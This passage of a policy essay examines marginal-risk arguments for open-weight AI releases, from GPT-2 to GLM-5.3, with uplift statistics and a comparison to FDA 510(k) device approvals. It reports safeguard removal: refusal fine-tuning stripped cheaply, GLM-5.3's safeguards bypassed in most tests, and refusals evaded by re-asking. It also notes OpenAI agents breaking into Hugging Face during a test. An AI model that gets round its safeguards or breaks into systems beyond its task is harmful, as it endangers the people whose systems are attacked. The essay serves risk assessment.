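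To simulate an attacker, OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests and gave other versions extra training in biology or cybersecurity. It assumed the attacker had expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

For biology, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with its own closed model o3. It used a version of o3 without refusals to approximate what an attacker could get by bypassing the public version's refusals. The table gives the results for the specially trained gpt-oss on OpenAI's four main biology tests.

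| Test | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is hard to look up | 80% | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 experts | Worse | Significantly better |

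The special training raised gpt-oss above the expert score on the long answers, where the released version scored zero because it refused to reply. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols. On average across four more tests run by the nonprofit SecureBio, the specially trained versions did about as well as o3 and about 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web browsing.

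OpenAI tested cybersecurity skills with puzzles in which the model has to break into a small, deliberately vulnerable system. Special training improved the scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each puzzle to solve 75% of them. No model succeeded in any of five simulated computer networks without hints.

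*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* concludes that gpt-oss may add a small amount of biological capability to what open-weight models already offer, but does not significantly advance the frontier. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

OpenAI based the release on more than marginal risk. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), its internal safety group also concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High capability in biology or cybersecurity, even with special training. Outsiders can't easily check that conclusion. METR (2025), which reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, asked for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds internally in advance, but it didn't share them. Readers can therefore see how gpt-oss compares with DeepSeek's model but not how far it was from the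 level OpenAI considers dangerous.

The evidence on marginal risk is also weaker than the conclusion suggests in two areas. In cybersecurity, o3 was the only comparison model, so the results don't show whether gpt-oss was better than the open-weight models that attackers could already download. In biology, gpt-oss did significantly better than other open-weight models at troubleshooting unpublished protocols, even without the special training. That test had only 52 questions, and a difference that is significant on so few questions is usually not tiny. The protocols were not online, so the answers are also less likely to have been in the models' training data.

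OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when they came out partway through its testing. According to the model card, these two models were capable enough that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. SecureBio had already finished its tests and could not include them. A developer that takes longer to test its model may find the tests easier to pass, because rivals keep releasing models that raise the baseline.

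### Special training for only one side

OpenAI gave special training to gpt-oss but not to the three open-weight models, and it acknowledges that it therefore underestimated the worst those models could do. As a hypothetical example, suppose gpt-oss scores 60 after special training and a rival scores 55 as released, so the measured difference is 5 points. If the same training would raise the rival to 59, the release of gpt-oss gives an attacker only 1 extra point.

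The measured difference is therefore an upper limit on what gpt-oss adds on that test, provided that the training wouldn't make the rival worse. This error overstates the marginal risk, which makes OpenAI's finding of a small risk more believable. OpenAI also compared the released version of gpt-oss, without web browsing, with the rivals as released. On most biology tests, at least one rival scored at or near the same level. That comparison is fairer, but it doesn't show what an attacker could achieve, and it would miss a model that improves unusually much with further training.

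Testing the rivals as released overstates the marginal risk and understates the existing absolute risk. In the example, attackers could already reach 59 before gpt-oss came out, but such a test would give 55.

A later developer could benefit from the error, perhaps without noticing. If its model scores 58 as released, and it uses OpenAI's published 60 as the baseline, it will report that its model is 2 points less dangerous than gpt-oss. But if special training would raise the model's score to 66, the release would add 6 points to that baseline.

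### gpt-oss against a world without AI

The marginal risk of gpt-oss looks small because the baseline already included capable models. OpenAI's study doesn't show how much gpt-oss would help someone who otherwise had only the internet. It reports expert scores, which show how skilled a model is, but no scores for novices working without AI.

A trial with three groups could supply the missing figures. All three would attempt the same task, preferably in a laboratory:

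1. novices with only the internet;
2. novices with the internet and the best open-weight model released before gpt-oss;
3. novices with the internet and the specially trained gpt-oss.

The difference between the third and second groups would be the marginal risk of the release, and the difference between the third and first would be the uplift over a world without AI. None of the studies described here has all three groups.

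SecureBio's four tests of gpt-oss were also among the eight sets of problems in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The specially trained gpt-oss did about as well on those four tests as o3, one of the models that novices in the trial could use. Those novices were about four times as accurate as people with only the internet. As a rough guess, then, the same model that scores a few points higher than DeepSeek's on written biology problems may greatly improve on what people can do with the internet alone.

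This is a guess because the novices could combine several models, and only ten people worked on the written problems. It also applies only to problems on a screen. Hong and colleagues found no significant effect on the main measure in the laboratory trial, where participants could also use o3. Compared with a fixed baseline, gpt-oss therefore probably gives large uplift in answering questions and an unknown, perhaps modest, uplift in practical work.

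### Increases too small to detect

Under a moving baseline, increases in risk that are too small to detect can accumulate, as in the earlier example of ten successive models. A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, so a trial with low power is more likely to miss these increases.

Suppose that novices succeed at a laboratory task 55% of the time, which is about the internet-only group's success rate at growing cells, and that six successive releases each raise this rate by 4 percentage points, bringing it to 79%. Each developer runs a trial with 77 new volunteers using its model and 77 using the previous one. It reports an increase only if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time.

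The standard error measures how much the difference between two groups varies by chance. For the first release it is

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 77 + 0.59 × 0.41 / 77) ≈ 0.080

or 8 points. To count as significant, the observed increase has to be at least 1.645 times that, or about 13 points. The real increase is only 4 points, so the trial will reach 13 only when chance adds another 9, which happens about 13% of the time.

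| Comparison | Real increase | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| First release with the starting point | 4 points | 13% |
| Sixth release with the fifth | 4 points | 15% |
| Sixth release with the starting point | 24 points | 95% |

The chance that all six trials detect no increase is about 42%. A single positive result would be weak evidence, because six trials of models that added nothing would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time.

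Larger trials would help, but a developer would need about 1,900 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point increase. That is roughly 25 times as many as in the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million according to METR. Most of that cost was fixed, so a larger trial would not cost 25 times as much, but it is hardly realistic to recruit and supervise so many novices for eight weeks before each release.

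Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat but have the same difficulty. OpenAI says some of its confidence intervals were several percentage points wide, which made it hard to tell whether two models were comparable. OpenAI also warns in its study that a series of open-weight releases could reach High or Critical capability without any clear jump, so it advises developers to consider absolute risk as well.

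A developer that reports "no significant difference" should therefore also report the largest increase consistent with its data. For the main measure in the laboratory trial, that upper limit was a 2.6-fold rise in the success rate.

### Following more than one release

Each of these experiments measures either a single step from what was already available or the difference from a world without AI at a single time. Anthropic has come closer to measuring a series of steps, with trials of novices using Claude 3.7 and later Claude 4. Zhang and colleagues report that these trials found notable uplift in acquiring biological weapons. But the trials cover only two generations of models from one company, and Zhang and colleagues criticize earlier uplift studies for having as few as 8 to 10 participants. No published trial appears to have compared successive releases by several developers with a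 constant baseline.

Benchmarks with a fixed expert score allow comparisons over several years. They were most useful while models scored below experts, because a low score could help rule out a danger. Models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so an even higher score is weak evidence of what a novice could do in a laboratory.

METR's post proposes running large trials about twice a year, or continuously, with new participants joining as new models come out. Companies would still use benchmarks for individual releases and would check those benchmarks against the trial results. If the organizers kept the same tasks and an internet-only group, they could also measure how much the models' total effect had grown.

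The post limits this proposal to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, which excludes open-weight models. A trial of an open-weight model could still change the decision about whether to release the next one.

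## The record of open-weight releases from 2019 to 2026

Developers have publicly explained their open-weight releases since 2019. Those explanations can show whether marginal-risk reasoning has worked like a ratchet, turning in only one direction.

It helps to state in advance what a ratchet would look like:

1. A developer cites an earlier release to justify its own.
2. Another developer later cites that developer's release.
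3. Testing or safeguards weaken along the way.

Evidence against a ratchet would include developers releasing models without comparing them with anything, or a developer holding a model back because it went beyond what was already available. Even if all three signs appeared, marginal-risk reasoning might not have caused the releases, because a company that wants to release a model for commercial reasons can look for a justification afterwards.

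### From GPT-2 to Llama 3.1

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that generates text, in February 2019. It published only the smallest of four versions at first because it feared people would use the largest to produce fake news and spam. It released the two middle versions in May and August, and the largest in November.

OpenAI justified releasing the largest version of GPT-2 in 2019 partly by comparing it with the version it had released that August. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from different versions on a ten-point scale. The largest version scored 6.91, the August version 6.72 and the May version 6.07. OpenAI wrote that the small gain over the August version made it more inclined to publish. That gain was 0.19 points, while the gain over the May version was 0.84 points, more than four times as large.

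OpenAI's other reasons were that it had found no strong evidence of misuse in nine months and had built a detector that recognized about 95% of the largest version's output. Meanwhile, two Brown University students, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had built their own copy of that version for about $50,000 and published it, arguing in part that others could do the same.

In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model only to researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the forum 4chan. In July, Meta published the weights of Llama 2, free for most commercial uses.

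Meta had an obvious marginal-risk argument for releasing Llama 2 after the first Llama leaked, but it argued mostly from the benefits of openness. It also did far more safety work on Llama 2 than on the first Llama, which had no refusal training. Meta trained the chat versions of Llama 2 to refuse harmful requests, had more than 350 people try to provoke bad answers, and compared how often Llama 2 and rival models gave unsafe answers to about 2,000 hostile prompts.

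Meta held back a mid-sized version of Llama 2 because it hadn't had time to test it enough, although it published a larger and more capable version the same day. A strict marginal comparison would have justified releasing the mid-sized model too, since it could do little that the larger one couldn't. Meta was evidently judging each model on its own test results. Gade and colleagues later showed in *BadLlama* (2023) that they could remove Llama 2's refusal training from one version for less than $200.

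When Meta published Llama 3.1 in July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a marginal-risk argument in the essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that the starting point should be whether a model can do more harm than information people can quickly find with a search engine. Meta used this fixed baseline in two uplift trials. In one, 62 employees attempted a simulated cyberattack, and in the other, pairs of participants spent six hours planning a fictitious chemical or biological attack. Meta found no significant uplift over the internet in either trial.

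### The US government adopts the comparison

A week after Llama 3.1 was released, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency that advises the president on communications policy, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. President Biden had requested the report in his 2023 executive order on AI.

NTIA compared open-weight models with closed models and with other technologies, such as search engines, so that open-weight models wouldn't face stricter rules than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights at that time or to rule out restrictions in the future. It therefore recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it against indicators of risk, and be ready to act.

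NTIA endorsed marginal-risk reasoning only in part, though its report is sometimes read as an official endorsement. It also wrote that the existence of unsafe systems doesn't make it wise to distribute another one, and its advice to leave open weights unrestricted depended on the government continuing to monitor the total risk.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, nevertheless does some of the monitoring by testing leading open-weight models, though it has published its assessments after the weights were public.

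### DeepSeek-R1 as a baseline

On the day of the revocation, DeepSeek published R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. In the accompanying paper, DeepSeek compared R1 with OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming but made no argument about risk. Researchers at Cisco soon tried 50 harmful prompts on R1, and it refused none of them. In September 2025, DeepSeek published its own safety results in a revised version of the paper in *Nature*, rating the model's built-in safety as moderate, roughly on a par with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

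By then R1 had already served as a baseline. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 and at first compared it mainly with an updated version of R1. OpenAI published a detailed study of the risks of its release, but the standard it used came from DeepSeek, which had said nothing about the risks of releasing R1. A moving baseline can rise in this way even if only one of the two developers considers marginal risk.

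In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel say OpenAI's approach may seem sensible but rests on "a moving target" and had no external oversight. They write that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

This apparent decline in testing isn't evidence that gpt-oss caused companies to test less. DeepSeek had published R1 without such tests seven months before gpt-oss, and there is no sign that either company cited gpt-oss as a reason to skip them. Companies already differed in their testing before OpenAI made its comparison.

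Users removed the refusals from gpt-oss, just as they had from Llama 2. Özcan and colleagues count hundreds of these modified versions of gpt-oss on the hosting site Hugging Face, and thousands across all open-weight models.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI have both estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones by finding an earlier closed model that does about as well on the same tests.

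| Tester and type of test | Open-weight model | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI, separate cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI, simulated network attack | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

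The separate tasks are the better evidence. AISI used 70 of them and gave each model five attempts. The easiest can be solved by someone with a general technical background, and the hardest need ten years of experience. The simulated attack has 32 steps through a corporate network of about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. The network has no active defenders. AISI relies less on the simulated attack because it has only a few such networks to test on.

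These estimates cover cyber capabilities and one overall score. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier given a range of four to eight months for general performance, based on other organizations' data.

On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude and an estimated $0.28 for DeepSeek. The two models would look about equal if compared only by score, but an attacker with a fixed budget could run DeepSeek's about 45 times as often. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused, mainly when asked to reverse-engineer software, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

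If the lag of four to seven months stays constant, open-weight models improve as fast as closed ones, so the lag delays risk but does not limit it. A developer could truthfully say every year that its model is half a year behind the frontier, while the abilities available without safeguards kept growing.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave it only to selected defenders. In July, AISI warned that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open-weight models would match a recent jump in closed models' cyber abilities. An open-weight model with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's came out in August.

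### Inkling's release assessment

Before that, in July, Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, published its first model, Inkling. This is the clearest example so far of a developer justifying a release against a moving baseline. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the decision "primarily" concerned whether it would add material risk beyond existing open-weight models. The company concluded that it was unlikely to do so.

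Thinking Machines tested Inkling more than many developers test their models. Its own tests covered weapons, hacking and a broad range of harmful requests, including ones that combine text with images or sound. Four outside organizations also tested the model before its release, including Apollo Research, which looked for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned the model to see how dangerous an attacker could make it. In the internal tests, Inkling did about as well as other open-weight models.

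Thinking Machines added that it is "important but not sufficient" for a model not to advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities. It also asked whether the model's ease of customization, or its ability to handle images and sound, would make existing harmful abilities easier to use. Capability comparisons can miss this, since two models with the same score may differ a good deal in how many people can use them.

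For future models, the company proposes staged release. A developer would begin with access it can monitor, such as use through its own servers, hosted fine-tuning, or access for vetted defenders. It would then widen access as far as the evidence supports at each stage. Defenders would use the early stages to prepare. The stages have to follow quickly, because defensive lessons from an old model soon lose their value.

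This differs from OpenAI's staging of GPT-2, where each stage released a larger model that nobody could withdraw. Thinking Machines would stage access to the same model, and most of the stages, though not the last, would be reversible.

The proposal also contains an argument that can let each release justify the next. Thinking Machines writes that a model held back today can become less risky as the ecosystem changes. Total risk falls if defenders have patched their systems, but if a rival has published something just as dangerous, only the marginal risk falls. The company describes readiness in terms of defenses, which is the sounder test, but it assessed Inkling mainly by comparing it with other models.

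Earlier open releases also helped Inkling more directly. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, in the final phase of training. An open-weight release can therefore both raise the baseline and make the next model easier to build. A comparison of the two models' risks wouldn't capture the second effect.

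### GLM-5.3

On August 14, 2026, Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 and said it would wait about two weeks before publishing the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted to test and strengthen its controls first because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

In the meantime only selected partners could use it. Baptista and Chen reported that Z.AI would reserve the most sensitive cyber functions for verified users. They quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese developer publicly citing safety as the reason for such a delay. Concordia helped Z.AI write its risk framework, so Wagner isn't disinterested, but the delay was a stricter step than DeepSeek took with R1. Its effect was limited because a developer can verify users on its own servers but not people who have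 downloaded the weights.

*GLM-5.3*, Z.AI's description of the model of the same name, states that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and owes all its gains to further training. It adds that the model's cyber capability developed faster than Z.AI expected, and that its scores on tests of exploiting flaws more than doubled.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so in principle anyone with enough skill, data and computing power could have brought the older model to a similar level. A developer that measured the baseline in July by testing GLM-5.2 as published would have missed this potential for improvement. OpenAI's gpt-oss study had the same limitation, because OpenAI gave special training only to its own model.

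### What the tests of GLM-5.3 found

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues published Anthropic's analysis of GLM-5.3, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, on September 29, 2026. They found that simple techniques bypassed the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques never worked against Anthropic's protected models. They concluded that the release significantly increases the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, but acknowledged that defenders can use these capabilities too.

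The comparison with Mythos Preview is the most striking part. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, summarizes the figures:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Building a complete exploit for a known flaw in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Taking full control of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test. In another trial, an Anthropic researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that reads files from a visitor's computer. Vonk estimates that removing the model's refusals costs about $1,200.

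Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.AI, but others reached similar conclusions. In a September 17 assessment cited by Fasano and colleagues, CAISI described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though GLM-5.3 trailed the leading closed models.

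The marginal risk of GLM-5.3 again depends on the baseline. Its release was a large step up from GLM-5.2. It was slightly less capable than Mythos Preview, but hardly any criminal could use Mythos Preview, because Anthropic had never released it to the public. An argument that GLM-5.3 added little risk would have to rely on other closed models with weak safeguards, and Anthropic's tests suggest that the safeguards on its own models, at least, held up.

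Marginal-risk reasoning, applied honestly with open-weight models as the baseline, would have led to a decision against publishing GLM-5.3's weights. The model did more than replicate existing abilities, so it went beyond the case that Z.AI's own risk framework treats as minimal risk. Its release brought the largest known jump in the abilities of downloadable models.

### Replies to the alarm

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* quotes a warning by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that open-weight models with such skills would speed up cyber threats, but says early tests suggest "the alarm may exceed the threat". Its evidence is a joint US and UK evaluation in July of Kimi K3, another Moonshot model. K3 did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its own choosing, on any of 41 tasks from the same browser test that Anthropic later used. The most capable closed models, without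 safeguards, did so on an average of 20.

The K3 result is good evidence about K3, but it can't show that GLM-5.3 is harmless, because GLM-5.3 later succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's run of the same test. The K3 result does help in interpreting those 50 successes. The attempts were presumably ten rounds of the 41 tasks, so GLM-5.3 succeeded about five times per round. If both teams counted successes in the same way, GLM-5.3 was level with the best closed model of April but far behind the best of July.

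Open-weight models can help defenders. When Z.AI released GLM-5.3, it also launched a service that uses the model to scan code, according to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026). *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of *MIT Technology Review*'s coverage, reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test in July. When Hugging Face investigated, its questions triggered the closed models' security filters, so it used an open model instead.

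The same digest describes the wider argument as a dispute between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who wants more American open models, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who urges caution. Both companies have money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic loses customers to those models.

Lawfare had pointed out earlier in the year that free, open models were improving quickly. It cited Kimi K2.5, which came out about two months after Claude Opus 4.5 and performed competitively on structured security tasks, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Such progress shortens the time during which withholding a closed model helps, but defenders can still make use of that time. Those working with Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 appeared.

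### Lambert's reassessment

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and favors open models, has publicly changed his position as evidence came in. In his April 2026 post *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he rejected much of the alarm but considered an open model at Mythos level a more nuanced case than earlier scares, because the weakness of the world's computer systems was already real rather than hypothetical.

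Early in the autumn he went further, concluding that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had crossed that threshold and its weights had been public for over a month, yet he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected that a leak would have led to more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden break. He argued that people who predicted unprecedented harm from current open models had made a claim that events could refute.

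October 2026 brought a burst of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on October 30, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier argument but says he is nervous about it. He now expects the industry to be forced into an expensive change in how it maintains software, and he is no longer sure that "fine" is the right word for that. He also gives more credit to people in AI safety who had predicted instability without predicting collapse.

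His strongest point is that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. He cites an exploit that the research group Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3. It is a website that can steal files from anyone who visits it in Firefox. A criminal would still have to get victims to visit the site and then find a way to profit from the files.

The argument about April is weaker. GLM-5.3's weights came out more than four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and defenders had used that time to find and repair flaws. A quiet September after those repairs is equally consistent with the delay having worked, so it doesn't show that April would have been quiet without them.

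### Who caused the autumn incidents

The evidence doesn't support a link between Black October and GLM-5.3, though the model's weights appeared only weeks before. According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026), security researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web, in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, which are closed. SC Media UK reported on October 26 that attackers had exploited decoy servers but that nobody had seen mass attacks.

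The number of disclosed flaws also rises when defenders check more code with better tools, even if attackers do nothing new. Lambert also mentions a large suspected theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, but notes that the industry is a poor indicator because it has a long history of hacks.

The July break-in at Hugging Face involved OpenAI's own models and happened by accident during testing. It has no bearing on whether publishing weights is dangerous.

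None of this rules out harm from open-weight models either. When a criminal misuses a closed model, the developer may find traces in its records. When a criminal runs an open-weight model on their own computer, the developer has no such records, and investigators would have to seize the machine to find any. If open-weight models contributed to some of the autumn's attacks, the public might never learn of it, so the lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence of safety.

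### Checking the sequence for a ratchet

The table lists the baseline each developer used in its public case for release, the tests it published and the protection it applied. Where an entry is "None known", the developer may still have made a comparison privately.

| Release | Baseline | Published safety testing | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2019 | Its own previous version | Credibility, detection, signs of misuse | Nine months of staged release |
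| Llama, February 2023 | None known | Bias and toxic language | Researchers only, until the leak |
| Llama 2, July 2023 | Rivals' rates of unsafe answers | Hostile prompts, manual probing | Refusal training |
| Llama 3.1, July 2024 | Internet search | Two uplift trials, manual probing | Refusal training, optional filters |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | None known | None at release | Some safety training |
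| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Open and closed models | Worst-case fine-tuning, outside review | Refusal training, filtered training data |
| Inkling, July 2026 | Existing open-weight models | Worst-case fine-tuning, four outside testers | Smaller version held until tested |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | None known | None known from Moonshot | None known |
| GLM-5.3, August 2026 | None known | Cyber benchmarks | Two-week delay, weak refusals |

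OpenAI cited earlier releases to justify releasing GPT-2 and later gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines did the same for Inkling.

A chain of such citations is harder to find. R1 was a baseline for gpt-oss, and Thinking Machines later compared Inkling with the open-weight models on the market, which included gpt-oss. But there were stronger models than gpt-oss by then, and Inkling would probably have passed without it. The record contains one clear link and one plausible link, which is weak evidence for a mechanism that is supposed to repeat with every release.

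Testing has not steadily weakened. The developers that argued from marginal risk, OpenAI and Thinking Machines, published more thorough tests than most of those that made no argument. A ratchet would produce the opposite pattern, but careful companies may simply be more likely both to test and to explain their decisions.

The time for scrutiny has shrunk. OpenAI took nine months to publish all of GPT-2, a model that could write a passable news story, while Z.AI took about two weeks to release a model that can break into a browser.

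The baselines also changed. Meta compared Llama 3.1 with internet search in 2024, while OpenAI in 2025 and Thinking Machines in 2026 used other models as the baseline. This is partly because few capable open-weight models existed before 2023. But a comparison with search would also have become much harder to pass, as the large uplift in the screen-based trial by Zhang and colleagues suggests. Whatever their motive, developers were using other models, the more lenient baseline, by the time a comparison with search would have mattered.

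### Other explanations for the releases

Cheaper training explains a good part of the sequence. Gokaslan and Cohen copied GPT-2 within months for $50,000. DeepSeek put the cost of the reasoning training for R1 at about $294,000, on top of roughly $5.6 million for the final training run of its base model. Z.AI got from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only two months, without a new base model. If the cost of matching last year's best model keeps falling, more companies can do so, and some will publish the result. Open-weight models would then follow the best models after a short and fairly steady lag, even if no developer considered marginal risk.

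National competition may explain why a company gives its model away, which low cost doesn't. Özcan and colleagues note that governments from Brussels to Beijing promote open AI, and that Washington considers it geostrategically valuable. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.AI published GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted two of Anthropic's models to citizens. Such restrictions make a freely available model more attractive abroad, although this one didn't cause the release, since Z.AI can't have trained a model in a day.

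As an explanation for open releases, commercial strategy fits the American companies best. Zuckerberg wrote in 2024 that selling access to models wasn't Meta's business model. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines doesn't aim to make money from Inkling but earns its revenue from Tinker, a tool customers use to fine-tune models. A free model that people want to customize helps that business.

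Meta's later conduct is the best test of this explanation. Fortune reports that the company has turned more toward closed models that customers would pay to use. It did so when the marginal-risk case for publishing was easier to make than ever because of strong Chinese models. If that case drove companies to publish, Meta should have become more open, but it became less open when its commercial interests changed.

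Several of the most consequential releases came from developers not known to have made a marginal-risk argument. R1 raised the open-weight baseline in 2025 and GLM-5.3 raised it in 2026, and a rule against marginal-risk reasoning would have affected neither release.

### How much the reasoning itself explains

Of the nine releases in the table, marginal-risk reasoning probably mattered most in the decision to release Inkling, since Thinking Machines says it based that decision mainly on added risk. The reasoning also mattered in the gpt-oss decision, but OpenAI had separately concluded that the model was below its threshold for High capability. For GPT-2, it was one of several considerations, and Gokaslan and Cohen had already published a copy of the model.

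None of these three releases appears to have been much more dangerous than the most dangerous model already available. This is the expected result if the developers measured correctly, because a comparison with the strongest existing model allows the release only of models that add little risk. The large increases in risk came from elsewhere and then became part of the baseline for later comparisons. So far, marginal-risk reasoning has done less to raise absolute risk than to keep anyone from counting the increases after they happen.

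The record can't show how often marginal-risk reasoning has led a developer to withhold a model. If a developer decides its model is too far ahead of the others and withholds the weights without announcing it, there is no release to study. Nine cases with several causes each are also too few to separate those causes with any confidence.

DeepSeek's next open-weight model may soon provide a better test. Under its new policy, DeepSeek will have to compare the model with the strongest open-weight model available, which for cyberattacks may well be GLM-5.3. If DeepSeek uses that comparison to justify releasing a model of similar ability, it will be treating the abilities that made Z.AI delay releasing its weights in August as adding no risk.

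## Medical devices and railways approved by comparison with earlier ones

Nine AI releases in seven years are a short record. Since 1976, US regulators have let medical devices onto the market by comparing them with earlier devices, and European railways also judge new systems against existing ones. Neither industry faces quite the same problem as AI developers, but both have approved products by comparison for decades, long enough for the weaknesses of the method to appear.

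### How the 510(k) route works

Until 1976, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) generally didn't review medical devices before they went on sale. A law passed that year sorted devices into three classes by risk. High-risk devices (Class III) were meant to go through premarket approval, which requires evidence that the device is safe and effective. Manufacturers of less risky devices only had to notify FDA at least 90 days before selling them. This route is called 510(k), after the section of the law that requires the notice.

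FDA's review is a comparison with a "predicate", a device that is already legally on the market. FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) describes the steps:

1. The manufacturer proposes one or more predicates.
2. FDA checks that the new device has the same intended use.
3. FDA compares the technology, such as materials, design and energy source. If it is the same, the new device is "substantially equivalent" and can go on sale.
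4. If the technology differs, FDA must find that the differences raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness, and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate.

The predicate (the earlier device used for comparison) may have been cleared the same way, and so on back to devices sold before May 28, 1976. FDA later asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent adviser on health policy, to review the whole process. Its report, *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), explains that expert panels had sorted the original devices into classes by type, without examining whether any particular device was safe.

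The 1976 law required a comparison with a device from before 1976, so the baseline was fixed. In 1990 Congress also allowed comparisons with later devices, and the baseline began to move.

By 2011, about a third of devices entering the market came through 510(k) and about 1% through premarket approval. Most of the rest needed no review. Among the moderate- and high-risk devices on which FDA reached a 510(k) decision in fiscal years 2005 to 2007, about 15% had new technology, and FDA found about 99.5% of those equivalent to earlier devices. The 99.5% figure excludes any applications that manufacturers abandoned before a decision.

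### The ancestry of a metal hip

In July 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL artificial hip without a clinical study. The hip, made by the Johnson & Johnson subsidiary DePuy, had a metal ball and a metal socket. Metal-on-metal hips were Class III (high-risk) devices, but Congress had temporarily let some older types of Class III device use the 510(k) route, and 19 types could still use it at the end of 2012.

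Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's predicates back more than five decades in *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, January 2013). They found 95 devices, including 52 socket components and 15 femoral heads and sleeves. Because one device can cite several predicates, the 95 form a branching family tree rather than a single line.

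RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) reports that DePuy compared the hip implant's surface, metal-on-metal joint and head size with those of earlier devices, although its head was larger. Each feature had a precedent, but no earlier device had combined all three. Ardaugh and his colleagues call this a "split predicate".

The earliest devices in the tree were three metal hips from before 1976: the McKee-Farrar, the Ring and the Sivash. Their makers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

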